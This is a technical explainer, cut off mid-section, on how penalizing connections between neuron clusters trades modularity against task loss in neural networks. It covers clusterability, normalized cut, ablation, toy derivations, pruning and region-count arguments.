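# The trade-off between enforced modularity and task performance in neural networks

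## How modularity and its cost are measured

A neural network is a stack of layers, each holding a list of numbers, one per neuron. To compute the next layer, the network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weight $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly neuron $i$ in one layer affects neuron $j$ in the next. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the task loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong.

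To enforce modularity, the person training a network divides its neurons into groups, called modules or clusters, and adds a penalty on weights between groups, because the task loss alone does not favour one wiring over another. The trained network then comes close to several smaller networks running side by side. The trade-off is between this separation and task performance.

Separate modules can make a network easier to study. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out that an analyst can inspect the modules of a modular system one at a time and then combine what she has learned. This works only if the modules exchange little information, which is why Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) train directly for low exchange in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Separate modules can also let a developer remove an unwanted capability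 by deleting the module that contains it, if the capability sits in one module and nothing else depends on that module. In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) add that engineers can reuse, recombine and replace modules.

### The penalty and the frontier

The usual set-up minimizes a sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$$

Here $P$ is the modularity penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength. At $\lambda = 0$, the network trains as usual, without the penalty. As $\lambda$ grows, the same connections between modules add more to the total loss, so the weights settle where $P$ is lower and the task loss is usually higher. Researchers have tried several versions of $P$, including a penalty on weights between clusters, a connection cost that multiplies each weight's magnitude by the distance it spans, and a plain penalty on the size of all weights.

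Each training run gives one point, made up of a level of modularity and a task loss. Repeating the run at many values of $\lambda$ and keeping the lowest task loss at each level of modularity gives the frontier. The height of the frontier above the loss at $\lambda = 0$ is how much separation raises the task loss. The plot uses the task loss alone because $L_{\text{total}}$ rises with $\lambda$ even if the network has not changed. A frontier can be flat at first and then climb, and where it is flat, more separation does not raise the task loss. Golechha and colleagues define a layer's "maximum clusterability" as the most separation it reaches before performance starts to degrade, which corresponds to the end of the flat stretch.

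Researchers can also control modularity without a penalty. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), they inject noise during training and vary its strength. In a small network with few parameters for its task, stronger noise produced more modular connections but also a higher test loss, measured without noise over 5 independent runs. They ran their main simulations at a noise strength of 0.1, near the point where the two effects balance, though others could reasonably have chosen a different trade-off.

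### Clusterability and normalized cut

A frontier needs a number for its modularity axis. Golechha and colleagues use clusterability, the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \, \mathbb{I}(i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster})}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Complete separation gives $C = 1$. With $k$ clusters of equal size, a fraction $1/k$ of the matrix entries lies inside clusters, so random weights give $C$ of about $1/k$. Ordinary networks score close to this chance level. Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find a good split into two clusters for a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and got $C$ of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

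Filan and colleagues use the normalized cut, or n-cut, an older measure that Shi and Malik devised for dividing images into regions. They treat the network as a graph in which every neuron is a point and every connection is a line with weight $|W_{ij}|$. For clusters $X_1, \ldots, X_k$:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_m, \bar{X}_m)}{\text{vol}(X_m)}$$

The numerator is the total weight on connections that leave cluster $X_m$. The denominator sums the weight attached to each neuron in the cluster, so a connection inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. An n-cut of zero means the clusters are completely separate, and $k$ equal clusters with uniform weights have an n-cut of $k - 1$. If a cluster is picked at random, and then one of its connection ends is picked with probability proportional to weight, n-cut$/k$ is the probability that the connection leads out of the cluster.

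A small example shows how much $C$ and n-cut can differ. A layer has four input neurons and four output neurons. One cluster contains the first two of each, and another contains the last two of each. Eight of the sixteen weights are inside clusters, and eight cross between them. If every inside weight is 1 and every cross weight is $w$, then $C = 8/(8 + 8w^2) = 1/(1 + w^2)$. The weights leaving each cluster sum to $8w$, and each cluster's volume is $8 + 8w$, so n-cut is $2w/(1 + w)$.

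| Cross weight $w$ | $C$ | n-cut | Share of each cluster's connection weight that crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 9% |

In the bottom row, $C$ is nearly perfect even though 9% of each cluster's connection weight still crosses the boundary. This happens because $C$ squares each weight, so a weight of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. A penalty based on $C$ therefore penalizes large weights between clusters strongly but small ones hardly at all, and these can add up in a wide layer.

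$C$ also covers only the matrices that the experimenter selects. In the CIFAR-10 network that Golechha and colleagues trained for modularity, the penalty acted on 1,024 connections out of 271,424 parameters. A perfect score there means that signals do not cross between modules at that layer, but they may still mix elsewhere.

The n-cut can also mislead, because Filan and colleagues do not fix the clusters beforehand. An algorithm searches for a good split, and it will find a better-looking one whenever a few weights are much larger than the rest, however they are arranged. So they shuffle the weights within each layer, run the algorithm again, and check whether the real network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. In one experiment, they trained 10 small networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits with a regularizer meant to lower n-cut, and 10 without. The average n-cut was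 10.02 without the regularizer and 8.93 with it (with 12 clusters, where uniform weights would give 11). But the shuffled copies of the regularized networks averaged 8.14, so a random arrangement of the same weights was more clusterable than the trained one. The regularized networks beat their shuffled copies only after pruning, which deletes most of the small weights, at 5.51 against 6.31. Fixing the clusters in advance avoids this problem, since shuffled weights then give $C$ of about $1/k$ whatever their sizes.

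### Structural and functional separation

Both numbers are calculated from the weights alone, so they measure structural separation, or how weak or absent the connections between modules are. Someone who wants to study or delete a module also needs functional separation, meaning each module does its own job and removing it harms that job and little else. Sun and Guyon list module autonomy and functional specialization as different properties, and note that modularity has no generally accepted definition.

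Ablation is the standard way to look for functional separation. Golechha and colleagues switch off all modules except one to test whether that module is sufficient for a task, and switch off a single module to test whether it is necessary. In their modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. However, the clusters of a network trained without the penalty also specialized in particular classes. Across the tasks tested, training for high $C$ did not make modules more specialized.

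A neuron can be switched off, or ablated, by setting its activation to zero or to its average, but this can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. A drop in accuracy may then reflect that unusual state rather than the loss of the neuron's function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses counterfactual ablation instead, which replaces the activation with the value it takes on an alternative input. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zero, mean and counterfactual ablation all gave the same modular pattern, but counterfactual ablation caused the largest drop in accuracy because it steers the model toward a wrong answer. A comparison between two networks therefore has to use the same method for both.

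How much structural separation does it take to get the functional kind? Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a test case where they could set the first and measure the second. Two subnetworks of 100 neurons each received one handwritten digit, and the whole network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even. Each subnetwork could specialize in its own digit, since only one bit, odd or even, needed to cross. The experimenters varied the fraction $p$ of possible cross-connections from a single one in each direction up to all 10,000. They measured structural modularity with a standard graph score, $Q$, which for this design is

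$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

and cannot exceed 0.5. For functional specialization they used three different measures, with 10 repeats. On two of the three, specialization began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 cross-connections each way. The remaining measure rose earlier, but not by much until $Q$ was around 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$ the subnetworks could show little or no specialization.

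In the worked example, if every connection carries the same weight, $Q$ for two equal groups is $C - 0.5$. The rise at $Q = 0.49$ then corresponds to $C = 0.99$, the bottom row of the table, and a $C$ of 0.85, which seems high, corresponds to a network that may have no functional modules. One toy task cannot establish the threshold for other networks. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), the later, published form of the work, adds that specialization appeared only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and preferentially when resources were tight. The general finding that structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialization held across several architectures.

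Functional modules can also form without preset groups. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five arithmetic rules at once, with a penalty on the absolute size of all weights. They silenced each weight in turn to see which rules the network then performed worse. When they kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule, the remaining subnetwork still performed that rule well but did worse on the others. They also scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single rule. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 at a penalty strength of 5, over 30 runs each.

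### Modules that do not line up with neurons

Those tests all treat a module as a set of neurons or single weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, question that choice. Two functions could use the same neurons without interfering if each depends on its own combinations of neuron activity. The functions would then occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions in the space of all activity patterns.

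To find such subspaces they learn a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the graph score above) that converts the activity $\mathbf{h}$ of a layer into new coordinates $\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h}$. One block of coordinates is for function A, one for function B, and a residual block holds everything else. They compare increasingly flexible kinds of matrix. A permutation only regroups neurons, an orthogonal matrix rotates the space, and a general invertible matrix may also stretch and shear it within a limit. For recurrent networks, which update the same neurons step after step, they then set one block to zero at every step, convert back to neuron activity, and measure accuracy on both tasks. The result is a double dissociation index:

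$$D = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\bigr)$$

Here $s_A$ is the accuracy that task A loses when its own block is set to zero, and $c_A$ is the accuracy it loses when the block for B is set to zero; $s_B$ and $c_B$ are the same quantities for task B. The index is the smaller of $s_A$ and $s_B$ minus the larger of $c_A$ and $c_B$. In one experiment, 256-unit networks classified either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on each. Removing the motion subspace cut motion accuracy to 50.8%, close to chance, and left colour accuracy at 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace cut colour accuracy to 55.8% and left motion accuracy at 84.6%. From these averages, the index is $0.314 - 0.036$, or about 0.28.

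The contrast is sharpest in 256-unit networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For a pair of tasks with no computation in common, a network with the tanh activation function scored 0.00 when Saha and colleagues ablated sets of neurons, 0.37 after a learned rotation, and 0.47 after a general linear change of basis. The neuron-level test therefore detects no modules for the two tasks, even though each can be disabled largely without impairing the other. A network with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, scored 0.59 without a change of basis, so the choice of activation function affects whether functions line up with neurons.

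Saha and colleagues tested whether their method finds "modules" where none exist, as a flexible enough matrix might. On the motion and colour networks, the index averaged 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching, and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled targets. On Swin-B, an image-recognition network, they looked for separate content and style subspaces by checking which images lie close together in each. Images of matching style were 16.1 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and images of matching content were 5.3 times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. When they shuffled the labels, both ratios fell to about 1, the chance level. The method also did not separate tasks that share their core computation. For such pairs in the 11-task networks, the index never exceeded 0.052 at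 any setting.

These controls make it hard to dismiss the subspaces as artefacts, but the evidence is uneven across networks. The ablations were done on small recurrent networks. For the vision models and the language models (two sizes of Pythia, and GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters), the evidence is retrieval of similar images and sentences, which shows where information is located but not whether the network relies on it. The ResNet family of vision models showed almost no separation of content from style. Even in the motion and colour networks, removing the residual block lowered performance on both tasks to about 72%, so the two functions overlap considerably.

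The finding matters for the cost of modularity because penalties such as one built on $C$ act on weights between neurons. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activity and another on the difference, and suppose a layer triples the sum and leaves the difference unchanged. The two functions never mix. Written in terms of neurons, the weight matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

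With each neuron in its own cluster, this layer scores $C = 0.80$ and an n-cut of 0.67, the same values as the middle row of the table. A penalty on cross weights would penalize this layer even though its functions are already separate. In a purely linear network, the weights could rotate until the functions matched the neurons, with no loss of accuracy. Real networks apply tanh or ReLU to each neuron separately, so a rotated network generally computes something different, and aligning the functions with neurons may itself reduce accuracy.

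A measured drop in performance can therefore come from both separating the functions and aligning them with neurons. Saha and colleagues studied networks trained without a modularity penalty, so how much each contributes remains an open question. Alignment is still useful, because anyone can delete a group of neurons, whereas deleting a subspace requires first learning the right change of basis from labelled examples.

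### What a fair frontier needs

The drop in performance from a modularity penalty should be measured against a network of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute, at $\lambda = 0$. Pruning should also match, as the small digit networks of Filan and colleagues show. Without pruning, test accuracy was about the same with their regularizer (95.9%) as without it (95.7%). With pruning, accuracy was 89.6% with the regularizer and 93.4% without it, a drop of 3.8 points. Comparing the pruned, regularized networks with the unpruned, unregularized ones would give a drop of 6.1 points, which wrongly includes the damage done by pruning. Equal compute matters most for language models, because their loss keeps falling with more training. For these models, the drop in performance can also be expressed as the fraction of its training compute that the baseline needs to reach the penalized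 model's loss.

Several runs from different random starts are necessary because many of the reported performance losses are small. For example, 95.9% and 95.7% are averages over 10 networks per condition, and a gap that small is not enough to conclude that the regularizer helps.

A modularity penalty restricts what the network can fit, which tends to raise training loss, but it may also lower test loss by keeping the network from memorizing the training examples. In that case, a frontier drawn only from training loss would show worse performance even though the network does better on new examples.

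Finally, a frontier should include a measure of functional separation alongside $C$ or n-cut. With $C$ alone, modularity may seem to reduce performance only slightly because the modules still exchange information through many small weights. Functional scores can also hide a loss in performance. Shi and colleagues divide each subnetwork's accuracy by that of the full network it came from, which is the right way to test whether the subnetwork keeps its function. But both networks come from the same penalized training run, so the ratio would not show whether the penalty had made the whole network worse.

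## Why cutting connections between modules can raise the loss

The smallest network with a frontier has one cross connection. A module has to output $x_1 + s x_2$. It owns the input $x_1$, while $x_2$ belongs to another module and arrives only through a cross weight $w$. The number $s$ sets how much the task depends on $x_2$. Let the two inputs be independent, each with mean zero and variance one, and let the module have the correct weight of 1 on $x_1$. Its output is $x_1 + w x_2$, so its error is $(s-w)x_2$, and half the mean squared error is $\frac{1}{2}(s-w)^2$. With a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ at strength $\lambda$, training minimizes

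$$L_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $-(s-w) + \lambda w$, which is zero at

$$w = \frac{s}{1+\lambda}$$

Putting this $w$ back into the task loss gives the excess over the unpenalized network, whose loss is zero:

$$\text{excess loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2$$

For $s = 0.5$ the frontier looks like this, where $C$ is the clusterability of the two weights, $1/(1+w^2)$:

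| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Cross weight $w$ | Squared cross weight removed | $C$ | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 75% | 0.94 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 99% | 0.998 | 0.101 |
| unlimited | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.125 |

### Why mild penalties look free

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty removes 17% of the squared cross weight and raises the task loss by 0.001, less than 1% of the increase from full separation. Without a penalty, training ends at the minimum of the task loss, where the slope is zero. Moving $w$ a small distance $\delta$ from there toward zero adds $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2$ to the task loss but reduces the penalty term $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ by about $s\delta$, which is much larger when $\delta$ is small.

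Larger networks behave the same way if the loss and the penalty $P$ are smooth. If training has minimized the task loss plus $\lambda P$, any small change to the weights that lowers $P$ must raise the task loss by at least $\lambda$ times as much, or the sum would fall. So the frontier of task loss plotted against $P$ has slope $-\lambda$, and it is flat at $\lambda = 0$.

A small rise in loss under a mild penalty does little to predict the rise under a strong one. In the one-weight network, the excess loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.8% of the excess loss when the connection is cut completely, whether $s$ is 0.5 or 5. An experimenter who tries only mild penalties could easily miss a change that small and conclude that separation doesn't raise the loss.

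The loss rises steeply at the far end of the curve. At $\lambda = 9$, 99% of the squared cross weight is gone and $C$ is 0.998, but removing the last 1% adds another 0.024 to the loss, about a fifth of the total increase. Small weights barely affect $C$, so a curve that stops at a nearly perfect $C$ leaves out a substantial part of the increase in loss.

A penalty on $|w|$ traces the same curve of loss against $w$ as the squared penalty, but it can bring $w$ all the way to zero, which the squared penalty only approaches. The solution under the absolute penalty is $w = s - \lambda$ until $\lambda$ reaches $s$, and zero for any larger $\lambda$. The two penalties also reduce multiple cross weights differently. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the squared penalty shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, while the absolute penalty sets the smallest to zero first.

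*Getting Away with More Network Pruning* (Cai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar flat start in pruning experiments, where networks can lose many connections with little or no effect on accuracy. Beyond a critical level of sparsity, however, accuracy drops suddenly. The one-weight curve has no such sudden change. The pruning pattern looks more like the result of removing redundant connections until none are left.

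### When another signal can stand in

If $s = 0$, the module does not need $x_2$, so separation does not raise the loss at any penalty strength. In a linear layer with many independent inputs of unit variance, the one-weight calculation applies to each cross connection, so full separation raises the loss by half the sum of the squared ideal cross weights. The layer loses a fraction $1 - C$ of its output variance, where $C$ is the clusterability of the ideal weights. In the example, that is 0.25 out of 1.25, or 20%.

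The normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues had a $C$ of about 0.6 with two clusters. By this calculation, cutting the connections between the clusters would remove 40% of a layer's output variance. But the calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and that the rest of the network stays as it is, and neither is true in practice.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation $\rho$. A module that cannot see $x_2$ can still estimate it, because the best linear guess of $x_2$ from $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$. So the module raises its weight on $x_1$ from 1 to $1 + \rho s$. What it still misses is $s(x_2 - \rho x_1)$, which has variance $s^2(1-\rho^2)$, and full separation costs

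$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2(1-\rho^2)$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, that is 0.045, compared with 0.125 for independent inputs. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, then $\rho = 1$ and separation is free. A given penalty also goes further when the inputs overlap. Repeating the minimization with the weight on $x_1$ free to adjust gives

$$w = s\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\lambda}$$

so at $\rho = 0.8$ a penalty strength of 0.1 removes 39% of the squared cross weight, more than twice the 17% it removes from independent inputs.

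The lower cost depends on the adjustment. If someone deletes the cross weight from a finished network and leaves the weight on $x_1$ at 1, the loss rises by the full 0.125, whatever the correlation. Pruning research has a general formula for the adjusted case. The Optimal Brain Surgeon algorithm, which *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) sets out, estimates the cost of deleting a weight $w_m$ as

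$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

and then updates the remaining weights. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the two-input example, $H$ is just the correlation matrix, $[H^{-1}]_{mm}$ is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and the formula gives $\frac{1}{2}s^2(1-\rho^2)$, along with the increase of $\rho s$ in the weight on $x_1$. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) derives the same formula and shows that treating the weights as independent turns it into an older method, Optimal Brain Damage, which here gives $\frac{1}{2}s^2$.

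Trained networks seem to contain this kind of overlap. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) pruned recurrent networks trained on eight cognitive tasks, without retraining them afterwards. Their rule, noise-prune, uses measurements of how neurons fluctuate under noisy input. It keeps a connection with positive weight $w_{ij}$ from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ with probability proportional to $w_{ij}\,\text{Var}(x_i - x_j)$. If the two neurons rise and fall together, the rule is likely to remove the connection, because they probably share information through other routes or receive similar inputs. The rule then strengthens the remaining connections.

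Averaged over pruning levels from 10% to 80%, noise-prune kept a larger fraction of the original network's accuracy than three other methods. The fraction was 0.174 higher than for deleting the smallest weights, 0.769 higher than for deleting weights at random, and 0.063 higher than for a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon adapted to recurrent networks. Pruning never improved overall performance. These results required strengthening the remaining connections, so the differences between methods do not measure redundancy alone.

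Random deletion brought the networks close to chance performance even when it removed few weights. Cutting a trained network into modules along a boundary drawn in advance may do damage closer to that of random deletion than to that of careful pruning, because the boundary selects connections by location rather than importance. A penalty during training does less damage because the other weights can adjust while the weights between modules shrink.

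Adjusting the remaining weight to compensate for a cut connection can raise the loss if the correlation between the inputs later changes. The module trained at $\rho = 0.8$ ends with a weight of 1.4 on $x_1$ and none on $x_2$. On data with independent inputs, its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(0.4^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.205$, compared with 0.125 for a module that kept a weight of 1 on $x_1$. The unseparated network avoids this increase because its weights of 1 and 0.5 are correct at any correlation.

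### Networks with many equally good solutions

With independent inputs, the one-weight network has a single best solution, so any movement away from it raises the loss. Large networks usually have a continuous set of solutions with the same training loss, so a penalty can move the weights along this set without raising the loss, at best until they reach the least connected solution in the set.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a two-weight example with ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of all weights. The model is $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it trains on one example, $1 + 1 = 2$. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly. Training starts at $(-1, 1)$ and reaches roughly $(0, 2)$ in about ten steps. The task loss then has almost no influence, and over a few hundred steps weight decay moves the weights along the line $w_1 + w_2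 = 2$ to about $(1, 1)$, the pair on that line with the smallest penalty. At that point the model can add any two numbers.

A modularity penalty would move the weights to a different point on the same line. If $x_1$ belongs to the module and the penalty falls only on $w_2$, the weights end at $(2, 0)$. $C$ rises from 0 to 1, and the training loss stays near zero all along the line. But the model then computes $2x_1$. On new pairs of independent numbers with unit variance, its mean squared error is 2, the same as at $(0, 2)$, while the weight-decay solution has an error of zero.

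This is an extreme case of the correlation result. The only training example has $x_1 = x_2$, so one input can replace the other perfectly in training but not at all afterwards. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) describes how this happens in linear regression with more weights than data. Every solution that fits the data is the smallest one plus some component that doesn't change predictions on the training data, and adding such a component can raise test error while training error remains zero. Here $(2, 0)$ is $(1, 1)$ plus $(1, -1)$, and $(1, -1)$ contributes nothing when $x_1 = x_2$. Separation that doesn't raise the training loss may therefore still raise the loss on new data, and less training data leaves more room for such an increase.

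Musat proves a version of this behaviour for general smooth networks with enough parameters to memorize their training data. Near the set of zero-loss weights, the gradient of the task loss becomes perpendicular to the set. It pulls the weights back if they leave the set but does not move them along it, so the penalty alone determines the direction of drift. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) reach a similar result under different assumptions in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. As the penalty strength $\lambda$ goes to zero, training first follows the unpenalized path quickly to a set of minima, then, at a time of order $1/\lambda$, drifts slowly along that set toward smaller weights. Their proof requires the unpenalized weights to stay bounded, so it does not cover classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because their unpenalized weights keep growing.

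Both theorems concern weight decay, but a smooth modularity penalty should drive a similar drift, because the perpendicular gradient comes from the task loss and does not depend on the penalty. It is less certain how far the drift will go. It follows the local slope of the penalty, so it can stop at a solution that no small move along the set improves, even if a much less connected one exists elsewhere. If a mild penalty needs time of order $1/\lambda$ to act, a short training run also ends before the weights have moved as far as they could without raising the task loss. A frontier drawn from short runs therefore makes separation appear to raise the loss more than it has to.

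### Spare neurons and copied computations

Suppose two modules need the same intermediate result, and a single neuron in one of them computes it. The other module has to receive the result through a cross connection. If the network has a spare neuron, each module can compute its own copy, and the cross connection can be removed without raising the loss, but the separated network uses more parameters. If the shared part has $m$ neurons with $n$ inputs each and $k$ modules need it, the copies add $(k-1)mn$ incoming weights. For 50 neurons with 100 inputs each and four modules, that is 15,000 weights in addition to the original 5,000.

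Copying a shared computation into each module works only if every module can reach the computation's inputs. In the one-weight network, adding spare neurons does not help, because $x_2$ has no other path into the module. In a network of fixed size, neurons that hold copies are also unavailable for other computations.

Some theory supports the idea that spare neurons let a network's weights change without raising its error. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) considers networks whose training has stalled. If such a network contains a neuron whose weights are all zero, small changes involving that neuron can reduce the total size of the weights without changing the squared error. The probability of having no such neuron falls exponentially with width. This result is about weight size, though, and applies to modularity only by analogy.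 Experiments are needed to measure how much extra width reduces the rise in loss from cutting connections.

Weight decay also works against giving each module its own copy of a shared neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have length 1 and it sends its output to each of two modules with weight 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so training can reach the scaling with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, for the shared neuron and 4 for two separate copies, 2 for each. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore favours sharing, and a modularity penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the difference.

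The same rescaling lets a network score well on modularity without separating its modules. Let $x_2$ first pass through a neuron in its own module with incoming weight $u$ and then cross the boundary with weight $w$, so the arriving signal is $uwx_2$. Every pair with $uw = s$ has the same loss. A penalty on $w$ alone can move the network from $u = 1$, $w = 0.5$ to $u = 10$, $w = 0.05$. This removes 99% of the squared cross weight, as in the $\lambda = 9$ row of the table, but the excess loss is zero and the receiving module depends on $x_2$ exactly as before. Weight decay on $u$ limits the effect, but a flat frontier in a network with unpenalized layers can still mean that the signal crosses the boundary through small weights with large inputs, which only an ablation would reveal.

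Some other changes that preserve the function are harmless, such as renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their weights. It therefore matters little which neurons the experimenter puts in which cluster at the start of training. Consistent with this, Golechha and colleagues found that choosing the initial clusters with an algorithm gave a slight advantage that did not survive training, and they went back to arbitrary groups. The rotations that Saha and colleagues used are generally not harmless in this sense.

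### Counting regions

Golechha and colleagues offer a different explanation of the cost, based on how many pieces a network's function can have. A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions of its input space. Crossing from one region to the next switches some neuron on or off. A layer of $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ patterns of on and off, and multiplying over the layers bounds the number of regions. They argue that when a layer splits into $k$ modules with $n^1, \ldots, n^k$ neurons, its factor of $2^n$ shrinks to

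$$2^{n^1} + \ldots + 2^{n^k}$$

which is far smaller. They conclude that modularity makes the function simpler at the cost of expressivity, the range of functions that the network can represent.

A pattern for the whole layer consists of one pattern from each module. When the modules have separate inputs, any pattern in one can occur with any pattern in another, so the counts should be multiplied, not added. The product $2^{n^1} \times \ldots \times 2^{n^k}$ equals $2^n$, so the upper bound for a separated layer is the same as for a fully connected one.

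In a layer with two inputs and four neurons, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that a single hidden layer has the most regions when these lines are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Stanley's *Hyperplane Arrangements* gives the count for $m$ such lines as $1 + m + \binom{m}{2}$, so four lines make 11 regions. If we separate the layer into two modules, each with one input and two neurons, the neurons that receive only $x_1$ switch along vertical lines and those that receive only $x_2$ switch along horizontal ones. Two vertical lines cut the plane into three strips, and two horizontal lines cut each strip into three, making $3 \times 3 = 9$ regions. The sum $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ is therefore too low.

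| Neurons (two inputs, two modules) | Regions, fully connected | Regions, separated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 211 | 121 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 2,601 |

So separation removes some regions, up to about half in this setting, but the reduction is far from exponential. With more inputs, separation can remove none. For example, if each of the two modules has two inputs and two neurons, the separated layer has $4 \times 4 = 16$ regions, the same number as a fully connected layer of four neurons on the same four inputs.

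It is also unclear how much the maximum number of regions matters. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that although deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, the average number in a randomly initialized network has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. However, Cai and colleagues observe that accuracy and the number of regions fall in much the same way as a network is pruned. They also very often got better accuracy when they chose how much to prune in each layer to keep their bound on the number of regions high than when they pruned all layers equally. Region counts may therefore be a useful guide to where to prune, even if they do not explain what a network loses when its modules are separated.

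Golechha and colleagues make a similar argument about features, the directions in a layer's activity that stand for particular concepts. A layer can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons, and the number grows exponentially with $n$. They again replace the single exponential with a sum over modules. As a claim about the whole layer, this has the same flaw, because a direction can still include neurons from several modules when the incoming weights are separated.

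Cutting connections can raise the loss by limiting the directions each module can use. If the next layer is also split, each module receives input only from its own neurons, so it cannot distinguish directions that differ only in other neurons. This can greatly reduce the number of usable directions. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which Golechha and colleagues rely on, guarantees room for about $e^{\epsilon^2 n/8}$ directions in $n$ neurons, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated distortion. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, that is about 268,000 directions for 400 neurons, but about 518 for each of two 200-neuron modules. These figures are guarantees, not maximum counts, so they give only a rough idea of the reduction.

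### Functions that mix inputs

A separated layer cannot combine inputs from different modules. If each module has its own output, as in the one-weight network, that output cannot use the other module's inputs. If the modules add their results into a common output, every input can contribute, but the output always has the form $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$. *Diagonal Rescaling For Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a twice differentiable function has this form exactly when its second derivatives across modules, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$, are zero everywhere, which means that the effect of changing $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$.

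The exclusive-or function breaks this rule. It is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output when $x_2 = 0$ and lowers it when $x_2 = 1$. Two fully connected ReLU neurons compute it:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

These two neurons switch along parallel lines and make only three regions. A separated layer with 100 neurons can make 2,601 regions but still cannot compute exclusive-or if the network only adds the modules' outputs. When all four input pairs are equally common, its best output is 0.5 for every pair, so it does no better than a network that ignores its inputs.

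A later layer can make up for the missing connections. If the separated layer passes $x_1$ and $x_2$ on and the next layer is fully connected, the same two neurons can mix them there. How much separating one matrix raises the loss therefore depends on whether the layers around it can still combine the modules' signals. If they can, the loss may hardly change.

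## Penalties on connections between clusters

Researchers can directly penalize connections between clusters by adding a modularity score to the training loss. Filan and colleagues did this with the normalized cut in 2021, and Golechha and colleagues later used clusterability. Both groups reported more modular networks with little or no loss of performance. Their evidence is strongest where the penalty covered a small part of the network or the task was easy to divide.

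### Penalizing the normalized cut

Filan and colleagues do not fix the clusters in advance, which makes n-cut hard to use in training. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, but when each neuron is assigned to exactly one cluster, a tiny change in the weights may move a neuron to a different cluster. Spectral clustering, the algorithm they use, also provides a smooth substitute for n-cut.

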